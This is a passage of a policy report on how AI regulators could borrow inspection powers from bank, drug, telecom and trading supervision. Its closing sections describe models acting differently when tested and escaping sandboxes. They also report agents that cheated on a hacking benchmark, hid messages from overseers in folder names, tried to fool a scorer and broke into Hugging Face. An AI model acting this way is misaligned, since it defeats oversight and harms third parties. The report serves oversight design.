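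Only the first reason applies strongly to AI developers. Customers who learn that a developer's board ignored a safety warning might cancel their subscriptions, but they can't start a run as a bank's depositors can. An AI supervisor should keep a working jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, but could publish findings about management much sooner than a bank supervisor would.

Banking law offers a model for publishing inspection reports. If a bank has not acted on the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may publish its examination report after giving 90 days' notice. Those periods could total seven months, and a frontier developer might release several models in that time, so an AI law would need shorter periods.

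### Skilled persons

British financial regulators can examine a firm without using their own staff. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require a report from a "skilled person", typically an accountant, lawyer or consultant with the right expertise. The regulator can appoint the skilled person itself or approve one chosen by the firm, and the firm pays in either case. Companies that have provided relevant services to the firm, such as a bank's software supplier, must also help the skilled person.

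The best-known report concerned Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling small businesses. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority appointed the consultancy Promontory as the skilled person, and Promontory worked with the accountants Mazars. They found widespread inappropriate treatment of customers. The regulator at first published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018. That July the regulator announced that, despite the findings, it could not discipline the bank's managers, largely because most commercial lending fell outside its rules.

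This method would probably transfer to AI more easily than any other part of bank supervision. An agency with a few dozen technical staff could hire evaluators for a particular question and bill the developer. The agency would also choose or approve the evaluator, whereas OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, and a developer under the FRONTIER Act would hire its own verifier. The agency could use the duty on suppliers to question a developer's data centre operators. Independent evaluators would be harder to find than in banking, because frontier AI has few testers with no ties to a given developer, while Britain has plenty of accountants with no ties to a given bank.

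### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies and their investors, is a good test of what supervisors' access achieves. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, although its supervisors could see almost anything they wanted.

The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it had sold some of them at a loss, and the next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

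The bank had a California charter, so its main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, not the OCC. Supervisors had criticised the bank repeatedly:

- Late in 2021 they issued six findings about liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it.
- In May 2022 they issued three more, about the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit.
- In the summer of 2022 they lowered its management rating.
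- In November 2022 they issued a finding about interest rate risk.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did too little to get the bank to fix the ones they identified. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency".

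Supervisors started preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed, according to a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited in News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. The article also says the Federal Reserve's review partly blamed a culture change under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. Quarles has disputed this, and Barr was hardly a neutral judge of Quarles's approach, but nobody seriously disputes that the findings were open.

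Sceptics of inspection can therefore point out that officials had the books, the staff and the authority, and the bank still collapsed with their criticisms unresolved. Supporters can reply that the supervisors found many of the right problems, which nobody would have learned from the bank's own statements. Both are right, because the supervisors mainly failed to act on what they knew. They were also late to identify the most important risk, and made their formal finding on interest rates only four months before the collapse.

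The public learned about most of this afterwards, too late for depositors to act on it. CCUL, a credit union association, notes that the Federal Reserve released more than two dozen documents containing confidential supervisory information with its review.

When the bank's model showed in 2022 that the bank had exceeded its own limit on interest rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. An AI developer whose model fails a safety test could change the test in a similar way. An inspector who sees only the final score would miss this, but one who can read earlier versions of the test and question staff has a good chance of catching it.

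### What an AI supervisor could take from banking

Bank supervision covers all of a bank's affairs, including activities that never become products. An AI supervisor with the same mandate could inspect a model used only in-house without first arguing about whether it has reached the market. Permanent supervisory teams are also more practical for half a dozen frontier developers than for thousands of banks.

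AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital requirement, though. Capital is roughly what the owners would lose before depositors lost anything. It is measured in dollars and the law sets minimums for it, so a supervisor can prove that a bank falls short. An AI supervisor has no comparable number to show that a model's safeguards are too weak, so most findings would resemble the vaguer ones about governance and risk management that officials were slow to enforce at Silicon Valley Bank.

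The obvious remedy is for the supervisor to attach a consequence and a deadline to each serious finding when it makes the finding. For example, a developer that had not fixed its test environment within 30 days could lose permission to run new agents in it. The developer should be able to ask for more time, but it would have to give its reasons, and the supervisor would have to knowingly approve the delay.

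AI supervision also lacks a trained workforce like banking's. American bank examiners learn a common method over several years, usually starting with smaller and simpler banks, but there are no small, simple frontier developers where AI examiners could train the same way.

### Inside the drug factory

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects medicine factories under section 704 of the federal drug law (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 374*). Inspectors may enter at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. They don't need the owner's consent, and courts have generally held that they don't need a warrant.

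At a plant that makes medicines for people, FDA inspectors can examine all "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities" that bear on whether the drugs break the law. Congress exempted some material, including financial data, prices, most personnel files and much research data. This power is narrower than a bank examiner's and better suited to its purpose, since an inspector checking whether tablets are sterile doesn't need to know what the company plans to charge for them.

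Before leaving, inspectors must give the firm a written report of any signs that a product is contaminated or that insanitary conditions could contaminate it. In practice, they list a wider range of observations on a document called Form 483. The firm learns at once what they think is wrong and can start to fix or prepare to dispute it. The European Commission's regulation on testing AI models gives developers no equivalent unless the Commission moves to fine them.

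Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to demand records before an inspection or instead of one. It must describe the records it wants and explain why it wants them, and the firm pays to produce them.

#### Before approval

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must name the factories that will make it. According to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, officials then decide, based on the risks, whether to visit, request records or rely on an earlier inspection. In a pre-approval inspection, they check whether the plant follows good manufacturing practice and is ready to make the drug, whether its process matches the application, and whether its data are reliable.

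The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 156 inspections in support of applications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The agency also reviewed records remotely in 141 cases.

These checks often affect the decision. The FDA analysed nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a factory. By May 2026 it had refused 28% of them in their current form. Factory problems contributed to 43% of those refusals, or about 12% of all submissions (nearly 1,200). In more than half of these cases, the factory already had compliance problems with the agency when the company applied. Drug companies therefore have a reason to choose a compliant factory even before an inspection.

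### Refusal as a defect in the product

Until 2012, the FDA could punish a factory for refusing inspection, but it might still need evidence about the factory's drugs to get them off the market, and the refusal kept it from getting that evidence. The AI Act has a similar problem. Congress solved the FDA's problem by changing the definition of an "adulterated" drug, which is illegal to sell. A drug now counts as adulterated if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection or refuses entry, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* calls this "a powerful bargaining tool".

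The law does not define what counts as delaying or limiting an inspection, so the FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing* (2024) gives examples. Several have close equivalents at an AI developer.

| What a drug maker might do | Explanation the FDA might accept | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask to move an agreed inspection date | Nothing is in production that day | Postponing a test until a damaged server is working |
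| Leave the inspector in a conference room without documents or people to question | Brief confusion on arrival | Giving testers an account that can't run anything |
| Keep the inspector out of a working area | The inspector hasn't yet put on the plant's protective clothing | Waiting for a security check of the tester's laptop |
| Produce records late | There are a great many of them | Needing an extra week to export months of logs |

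The AI Act has no such rule, so Norhaven, the invented developer, might do better by refusing a test than by failing it. A European version of the 2012 rule would let the Commission take a model off the market because its developer refused a test, so Norhaven would gain nothing by refusing in order to hide a bad result.

Under this rule, a firm that honestly believes officials have asked for too much must risk a ban on its product to object, and most firms will give in. The FDA promises to consider reasonable explanations, but it also decides which ones are reasonable. An AI version of the rule should ban a product only if the developer still refuses to comply after a judge has rejected its objection.

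Taking a product away also hurts its users. The FDA has allowed imports of some medicines from factories it had otherwise barred, because patients would have gone without them. Thousands of businesses may depend on a popular AI model. A regulator would be more willing to impose a smaller penalty, such as a ban on signing up new customers, than to withdraw the model, so a developer would take the smaller threat more seriously.

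### Getting into foreign factories

American officials have no right to enter a factory in India, so FDA inspectors depend on the owner letting them in. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, explains that inspectors don't issue their formal notice of inspection abroad, except at American military facilities.

Owners of foreign drug plants accept inspection because the FDA can stop their drugs at the border. The agency keeps a public list, Import Alert 66-79, of foreign plants that have refused inspection, and it can hold shipments from a listed plant without examining them. The FDA (2026) now mentions remote assessments in the alert as well as visits. It has also sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that refused its requests for records, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

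Inspecting foreign drug factories is a fairly uncontroversial form of extraterritorial reach. The United States claims authority only over the medicines that cross its border, not over the factory itself, and the owner can refuse inspection and sell elsewhere. The EU could describe its position the same way when it tells an American developer to open a model to inspection or leave the European market. But customs officers can't hold a model at a port of entry as they can a shipment of tablets.

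#### Notice

The FDA usually arrives unannounced for routine inspections of American drug factories, but for years it gave foreign plants advance notice, up to 12 weeks according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Sweeney attributes this partly to visas, translators, safety and cost. These are real difficulties, but 12 weeks also gives a plant plenty of time to hide defects and rewrite its records.

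The FDA began a trial of unannounced visits in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 it had made 114 trial inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced (NSF, *US FDA*, 2025). On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced visits to foreign plants generally. It also planned to clarify that inspectors should refuse hotels and taxis from the companies they inspect. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that the number of unannounced visits rose again the following year.

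The FDA made 546 drug quality inspections abroad in fiscal year 2025, up from 540 the year before. Inspections in the United States rose from 432 to 702.

The agency justified the new policy partly by saying it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, even though it warned foreign firms before visiting. But in its drug figures for 2025, inspectors recommended official action after 21.6% of inspections in the United States, 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China. The agency's claim also covered food and other products, so both the claim and the drug figures may be right. China's rate could be low because its plants are good, because they had time to tidy up, or because the agency visited different kinds of plants. The trial is supposed to help explain the difference by comparing announced and unannounced visits, but it was only about 61% complete in October 2025.

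Surprise inspections aren't always useful, even for medicines. The FDA normally notifies a factory before a pre-approval inspection because it wants the right staff there and, ideally, the production line running. An AI inspector could likewise give notice of a model test, but not of a visit to see safety records, which are easier to rewrite.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, once India's largest drug company, sold cheap generic medicines around the world. To show how long a drug stays effective, a manufacturer stores samples under set conditions and tests them at intervals, perhaps after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, then reported dates months apart. It also kept samples in a refrigerator before testing them, which slows the decay the tests are meant to measure, and did not tell the FDA.

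Each report looked normal by itself. An employee, Dinesh Thakur, brought the fraud to light. His manager had asked him in 2004 to check the company's data, and he found fabricated results across many products. When Ranbaxy's leaders did not act on the findings to his satisfaction, he resigned and wrote to the FDA in 2005.

Inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India in early 2006. They knew to compare the reported dates with the laboratory's original records and to ask about the samples in the refrigerator. The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs only in September 2008, about three years after Thakur's first message. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million.

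Inspectors were still finding problems in January 2014. At another Ranbaxy plant, in Toansa, staff had retested ingredients that failed until they got a passing result, and had not reported the failures.

An AI developer could do the same much faster. If its model fails a safety test, it can run the test fifty more times in an afternoon and report the best result. An official who requested the report would receive an accurate account of only one run. To find the other fifty, the official would need the computer's logs, and probably a tip from someone like Thakur. This is an argument for both entry powers and strong whistleblower protection, since inspectors had been approving paperwork that an insider knew was false.

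### What carries over from medicines

The FDA can judge a factory against written rules of good manufacturing practice, which the agency and industry have argued over for decades. AI developers have no settled rules for what makes a model safe, but many of the FDA's rules are not about what makes a drug safe either. Two of the most common reasons for its factory refusals were that companies had not properly investigated failed batches, and that their quality staff lacked written procedures or ignored them. An inspector could already check whether an AI developer investigated its failed tests and followed its own safety framework.

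Checking whether a developer follows its framework would catch carelessness more reliably than danger. An inspector who checked only the paperwork would have to pass a developer that followed a poor framework perfectly. The FDA avoids this problem because it separately decides, from clinical trials, whether a drug works and is safe enough to sell. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of a clinical trial.

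Staffing would be harder to copy. The FDA had 210 drug investigators in October 2025, according to Sweeney, including 20 on the team dedicated to foreign inspections. Fees from generic drug makers paid for 87 of the 210. MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025) cites a GAO finding that the agency hired 105 inspectors between 2022 and 2024 and lost about as many. About a third of those remaining lacked the experience to inspect a foreign plant alone. Some spend 15 weeks a year abroad, and some have described threats of violence from managers. The FDA has trouble keeping inspectors even after more than a century of practice. A new AI agency should expect more trouble, because the companies it inspects can offer its best people several times their salary.

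The United States has also tried using private inspectors where government inspection falls short. Section 704 allows the FDA to accredit independent organisations to inspect makers of medical devices, much as the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers for AI. These organisations can't have financial ties to manufacturers, and the FDA audits their work. But the scheme is voluntary, and manufacturers made little use of it in its first years. Few companies will pay for a private inspection when they can wait for a free government one that may never happen. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by making verification compulsory for the largest developers.

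The third difference is that AI systems change more often than medicines. A medicine's formula and manufacturing process stay much the same for years, and a company must tell the FDA about significant changes. AI developers replace their models every few months, and between releases they change the instructions, filters and tools around them, so inspectors may examine a system that no longer exists three months later.

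In one respect, though, AI is easier to inspect than medicines. Copies of a model's weights are identical, which a hash can confirm, whereas batches of tablets always differ slightly. Drug makers must keep reserve samples of each batch for later testing. AI developers could similarly keep every version they deploy, whether inside or outside the company, along with its filters and instructions. Each version would take up a few terabytes of storage, and officials investigating an incident could test the model that caused it instead of an improved later version.

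## Inspecting source code: telecom equipment and trading algorithms

Bank examiners and drug inspectors mostly look at records, premises and products. Officials have also tried to read private companies' source code, which may be worth more to its owner than any factory. Engineers with British security clearance have read the Chinese company Huawei's telecom software since 2010. American trading firms faced a similar demand in 2015 and defeated it.

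### The Huawei centre

Huawei began supplying the phone company BT in the mid-2000s. British officials worried that weaknesses in Huawei's equipment could let China spy on the network or shut it down. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who searched the company's products for flaws. No statute required this, but Huawei could hardly expect to keep selling equipment for critical networks if it refused.

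Every permanent member of staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that British intelligence officers hold. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. One recruit failed the vetting and had to leave. The building needed approval from government security teams, who assessed it, and from Huawei's headquarters, which accredited it to hold all the company's source code.

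In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called the centre a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended staffing it with employees of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. The government disagreed. Its National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, argued in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) that Huawei's own employees would get fuller access to its code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have restricted outsiders' access.

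Darroch's compromise left the staff on Huawei's payroll but gave the government more control over them. GCHQ would lead the hiring of senior staff, and a new Oversight Board would check the centre's work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, while the NCSC separately reviewed the quality of its technical work.

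The audits found mostly small problems. In 2020, for example, Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The board was more worried that year about a contractual matter that in practice had limited which products the NCSC could choose for the centre to examine. Even with full access to source code, inspectors learn little if the firm can influence which products they inspect.

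The centre was also small for its task. At the end of 2020, it had 39 staff to inspect one company's telecom equipment. The EU AI Office's unit for evaluating models from every developer started with 36 people.

### What the yearly reports found

According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre evaluated 39 products in 2018 and told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords. Some serious flaws the centre had already reported reappeared in newer versions. The board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

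The NCSC thought the defects came from poor engineering, not from interference by the Chinese state. Any attacker could exploit them. This finding was useful, and neither Huawei's advertising nor its American critics had led the public to expect it.

Getting Huawei to improve took much longer than finding the faults. Government experts first told the company to track its software versions properly in 2010. In 2016 the centre reported many of the same problems, and Huawei rejected the report. When Huawei later promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, the board described the money as a budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

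ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes a vulnerability from 2019 that Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, in 2020 Huawei fixed everything the centre reported, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products.

In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* puts the cost at up to £2 billion. The decision was triggered by new American sanctions, not by the centre's findings. The sanctions would have forced Huawei to change how it made its chips, and the NCSC doubted that it could still vouch for some of the resulting products. Sanctions had also disrupted the centre because it was part of a company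 on the sanctions list, and Huawei had to move it into a separate company.

Critics of the centre can say that it spent a decade documenting bad software that stayed in the network. Its defenders can reply that operators knew where the weaknesses were and could protect themselves, an advantage most other countries using the same equipment lacked. The defenders have the better case on engineering. But reading code could never have resolved the original worry about China, because it can't show what a government might order a company to put in the next update.

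The government has since replaced the Oversight Board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. If these arrangements don't include a public report, outsiders will know less about the equipment that remains.

### Proving that the code is the right code

The centre's hardest problem was proving that the code it examined was the code running in the network. Engineers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. A company could show inspectors clean source code but ship a binary built from different code, either deliberately or by accident.

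The centre tried to rule this out by showing "binary equivalence":

1. Huawei gives the centre the source code, with the compiler and settings it used.
2. The centre builds its own binary from them in Banbury.
3. It compares this binary with the one Huawei released to customers.
4. It explains any differences. A date stamp is harmless, for example, but an extra function is not.
5. Someone confirms that the operators have installed the released binary.

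The method only works if the same source and tools produce the same result every time, and Huawei's often did not. Its build machines contained leftover code from earlier products, some of its compilers could produce different output from the same input, and components with the same version number differed. When two binaries don't match under these conditions, an inspector can't tell whether the cause is sabotage or a disorderly build process.

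By early 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board doubted that the exercise was worth continuing unless Huawei first rebuilt its whole process. Huawei had achieved a repeatable build for only one product, for broadband networks, and British operators couldn't install that version because they lacked other software it needed. Huawei did better in 2020, when it supplied eight builds that the NCSC could link to their source, and it promised the same for all the network products it sold in Britain from that December.

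It took about ten years to establish, for a handful of products, that inspectors had been reading source code that matched the software in use. The board also warned that a perfect match does not show that the code is of good quality.

### From an agreement to a statute

The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* lets Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, send an operator an assessment notice, which may require the operator to test its network, admit officials to its premises and make staff available for interview. A test may put the network at risk only if it uses techniques that an attacker might use. Officials can't enter homes or demand legally privileged documents.

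An operator that breaches its security duties risks a fine of up to 10% of its relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day if the breach continues. Ofcom gives lower limits of £10 million, or £50,000 a day, for withholding information. Under its *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003*, Ofcom must also publish how often officials have entered premises under these notices. An AI law could copy that rule at almost no cost, and it would make a politically motivated series of visits easier to spot.

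The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* also lets ministers restrict operators' use of a particular supplier. Ofcom can then send an inspection notice to check whether an operator has obeyed, but section 19 gives the operator at least 28 days before it must comply. That is reasonable for equipment installed on thousands of masts, but an AI company could replace a model several times in that period.

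Assessment notices go to network operators, not to equipment makers. Ofcom can use one to inspect BT's network but not to make Huawei show its source code, so access to the code still depends largely on agreements and on the supplier's wish to keep its customers.

Ministers now want similar powers over suppliers to energy, transport, health and data centres. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that under the August proposals they could ban a supplier without naming it publicly or sending it the order. Huawei could respond by opening its code because it knew what officials suspected, but a company that doesn't know it is under suspicion can't offer to do the same.

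### India and the smartphone makers

In January 2026 Reuters reported that India was considering making a set of 83 smartphone security standards from 2023 legally binding. Chambers' *Smartphone companies forced to disclose source code* explains that the standards called for registered laboratories to review the source code of components that phone makers had developed themselves. Makers would also have to tell a government centre about major updates before release, and the centre could test them.

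MAIT, an industry association that represents Apple, Samsung, Google and Xiaomi, called source code review "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy, according to *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star. MAIT also said that no major country required such a review, and that seeking approval for updates was impractical because updates have to go out quickly. Apple had refused a Chinese request for its code between 2014 and 2016.

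MAIT's objection about updates is the strongest. A security update fixes a flaw that criminals may already be exploiting, so each day of official testing leaves hundreds of millions of phones exposed. AI developers could make the same argument about a fix for a jailbreak. The sensible answer is to release urgent fixes at once and inspect them afterwards. Calling source code review "not possible" is an exaggeration, since Huawei had let the Banbury centre read its code for 15 years, though the reviewers were Huawei's own employees, working in a building it had approved. The source code clauses in the USMCA and CPTPP trade agreements could not help the phone makers because India belongs to neither.

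The Press Information Bureau (2026) published a statement in which India's IT ministry denied any proposal to force smartphone makers to share source code. According to The Wire's *Union govt refutes report that it asked smartphone makers to disclose devices*, the bureau's fact-checkers called the news report of such a proposal "fake". MAIT then said that an official memorandum of 18 June 2025 had already removed the requirement. According to an article carried by LexisNexis (2026), makers now had to supply only an internal test report that left out intellectual property and gave the number of vulnerabilities by severity.

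These accounts are hard to reconcile. Reuters had seen a ministry document from December 2025 about the industry's objections, and its source said that MAIT had asked officials to drop the proposal only the week before. It is odd that anyone was still arguing about the requirement if it had been dropped in June. According to another LexisNexis article, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, responded to the denial by saying that the standards were still on the government's website. Either way, the makers kept their source code private, and under the June memorandum officials receive a count of the flaws each company has found in its own product but have no means to check it.

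### Regulation AT

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American markets in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a share index. Much of the trading is algorithmic: software decides what to buy or sell and sends the order in a fraction of a second. In May 2010 an automated program sold a huge number of index futures, and American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. This "flash crash" made regulators want to know more about trading software.

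In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Rule 1.81 would have made algorithmic traders keep their source code in a repository that recorded every change. Officials from the CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected the repository without a subpoena, according to an article by the law firm Crow & Cushing in Markets Media. The rule would have covered many firms already registered with the CFTC. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal; Proposes Principles-Based Electronic Trading Risk Framework*, some traders with direct electronic access to the exchanges would also have had to register for the first time.

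A trading firm's business often depends on keeping its code secret. A rival who learns when a program buys can buy a moment earlier and take the profit. Firms objected that one leak could ruin them, that the CFTC could not protect the code, and that officials could already subpoena it when they had a reason.

The CFTC revised the plan on 4 November 2016, by two votes to one. To demand source code, staff would now need either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the agency's own commissioners. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash crash fears subvert trade secret protection of source code* (2016) notes that officials could still obtain the code as part of routine market surveillance, and that a subpoena gives a firm safeguards such as the ability to challenge it.

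The commission's membership then changed, and in June 2020 it withdrew Regulation AT by three votes to two. The CFTC (2020) confirmed that it would not make firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the old plan a "likely unconstitutional overreach", as quoted in JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. Instead, the commission proposed general principles requiring exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading. Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, questioned what these principles would do differently, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*.

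### Were the traders right?

The traders' security argument grew stronger in 2017, when the SEC disclosed that its EDGAR filing system had been hacked. Stolen trading code would have been as easy to profit from as stolen earnings results. But officials could have reduced that risk by reading the code at the firm, as Huawei's inspectors did in Banbury, so it was a poor reason to exempt the code from inspection.

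The constitutional argument was weaker than Quintenz made it sound, because no court ever considered the rule. Futures firms already open many records to the CFTC without a subpoena, and bank examiners can read almost anything in a bank. The firms' best legal point was that they had to comply with a demand before anyone outside the agency could review it. Giving firms a few days to challenge a demand before a judge would have answered this objection.

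The CFTC could still use a subpoena, but a subpoena helps mainly after something has gone wrong, and by then a firm may have changed its program many times. The repository in Rule 1.81 would have preserved each version without threatening anyone's secrets, since the code would have stayed with its owner. The CFTC could have required a subpoena to read the code while still making firms preserve it, but it dropped both provisions.

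It is also unclear how much routine reading of source code would have achieved. The flash crash came from many trading programs reacting to one another, so an official who had read each program separately might not have predicted it.

The trading firm Knight Capital shows where inspection could help. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August, an old function on that server started running again, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. But an inspector who had read the new code would not have found the problem, because the eighth server wasn't running that code.

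### Is the tested model the one in use?

An AI inspector can make the same mistake. Suppose the European Commission's experts spend six weeks testing a model on machines set up by Norhaven, the invented developer. They then have to show that their results apply to what Norhaven's customers and staff use.

| | Huawei's equipment | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector examines | Source code | Weights on a test machine |
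| What changes before use | A compiler turns the code into a binary | The firm may compress the weights, and adds filters, hidden instructions and tools |
| How to match the two | Rebuild the binary and compare | Repeat the compression, compare hashes, then compare answers |
| What can still differ | The next update | The next update, or the model's behaviour when it recognises a test |

The model that a company submits for testing or publishes sometimes differs from the one people use. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in a public ranking of chatbots, where it came second. The version Meta had released ranked far lower. In 2024 the Stanford researchers Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's earlier Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 of them differed statistically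 from those of the weights Meta had published. The companies may have had innocent reasons, such as compressing the model to save money.

Compression also complicates the use of hashes. Developers often round a model's weights to shorter numbers so that it costs less to run. The rounded model may behave almost identically, but its hash will be completely different. Norhaven would have to give the experts its conversion program so they could round the tested weights themselves and check that the result matches the file on its servers. This is another test of binary equivalence, and it should usually be easier than it was for Huawei, because rounding numbers is much simpler than building telecom software.

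Matching the weights isn't enough, because a filter or hidden instructions can change the answers. Norhaven should therefore keep a dated list of every part of the service, including any smaller model that handles easy questions, with a hash for each. The experts could pick servers at random and compare them with the list, which would catch a mistake like Knight Capital's.

It would not reliably catch a firm that lies about what its machines are running. To catch that, the experts need to query the public model through ordinary subscriptions and compare its answers with the test model's. Suppose the test model complies with 1% of dangerous prompts and the public one with 3%. With 100 prompts each, the experts would expect one failure against three, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 each, they would expect 20 against 60, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

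The experts can't buy a subscription to a model that Norhaven uses only in-house, so they would need to send their prompts through an employee's account and rely more on server records and interviews. Matching is therefore hardest for these models, which officials already know least about.

Even if the inspected model has the same weights as the deployed one, it may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, in which case the test result doesn't describe the model in use. Huawei's inspectors didn't have to worry much about this problem. Experts can reduce the risk by making tests resemble real work and by checking logs of the model's behaviour outside tests.

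### What an AI developer's code can reveal

The Banbury engineers found hundreds of flaws partly because code determines how telecom software behaves, so an engineer can identify the line that lets an attacker in. But no line in an AI developer's code determines whether the model will help with a weapon, so reading the code can't replace testing the model.

The code still reveals things that no test of the model would. The training code shows what the developer rewarded, and may reveal that a safety score counted for very little. The code that runs the service shows whether a filter applies to every customer or exempts the largest ones. The code also shows whether monitoring covers staff accounts or only the public's.

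Code inspection would help most with containment. The test environment meant to keep a model off the internet is ordinary software, with permissions, passwords and network rules. In July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of such environments. Engineers like those in Banbury would know how to look for the security flaws, and could do so without seeing the weights or training methods that developers most want to protect.

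## What access the oversight of frontier AI needs

Officials can examine code to learn whether a model might escape from its test environment, but they have to test the model itself to learn whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Arguments over access would go better if officials and firms started from what the officials are trying to find out.

An overseer of frontier AI has six main questions. For each one, the table gives the least access that could produce a useful answer and the power, if any, that provides that access.

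| Question | Least access that could answer it | Power that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do dangerous things? | An API to a version without refusals or filters; also the weights, if the model may be holding back | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Do its safeguards hold? | An API to the version customers use, without the usual limits and suspensions | Article 92; anyone can run a weaker test with a subscription |
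| Does it behave differently when tested? | Logs of real use, including the model's raw reasoning, to compare with test results | Articles 91 and 92 |
| Could someone steal it, or could it escape? | Security records, the code of the test environment and permission to try to break in | Articles 91 and 92, though neither lets officials enter a data centre |
| What does the firm use in-house? | A list of every model, computing records and logs of staff use | Article 91, if the Act covers the model |
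| Is the firm following its own rules? | Minutes, test records, messages and interviews | Article 91 for documents; the FTC can compel testimony, but only on matters such as misleading customers |

The weights appear in only one row, while company records of some kind appear in four. A developer that worries mainly about its weights could let an overseer do most of this work without giving it access to them.

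Nearly all the powers to compel access are European. Tech Policy Press points out that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, works through voluntary agreements, so American officials need the developer's consent to test a model without its safeguards. The main gap in the EU's powers is that the Commission can demand written answers from a model developer but can question staff in person only when it inspects an AI system under Article 75a.

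### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of these distinctions because outside investigators published what they could and couldn't see. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve this way, and agents that drew an impossible task started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, Artifactory, and discovered that they could leave messages there in folder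 names.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and on 11 July this led them to break into Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

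#### What the investigators saw

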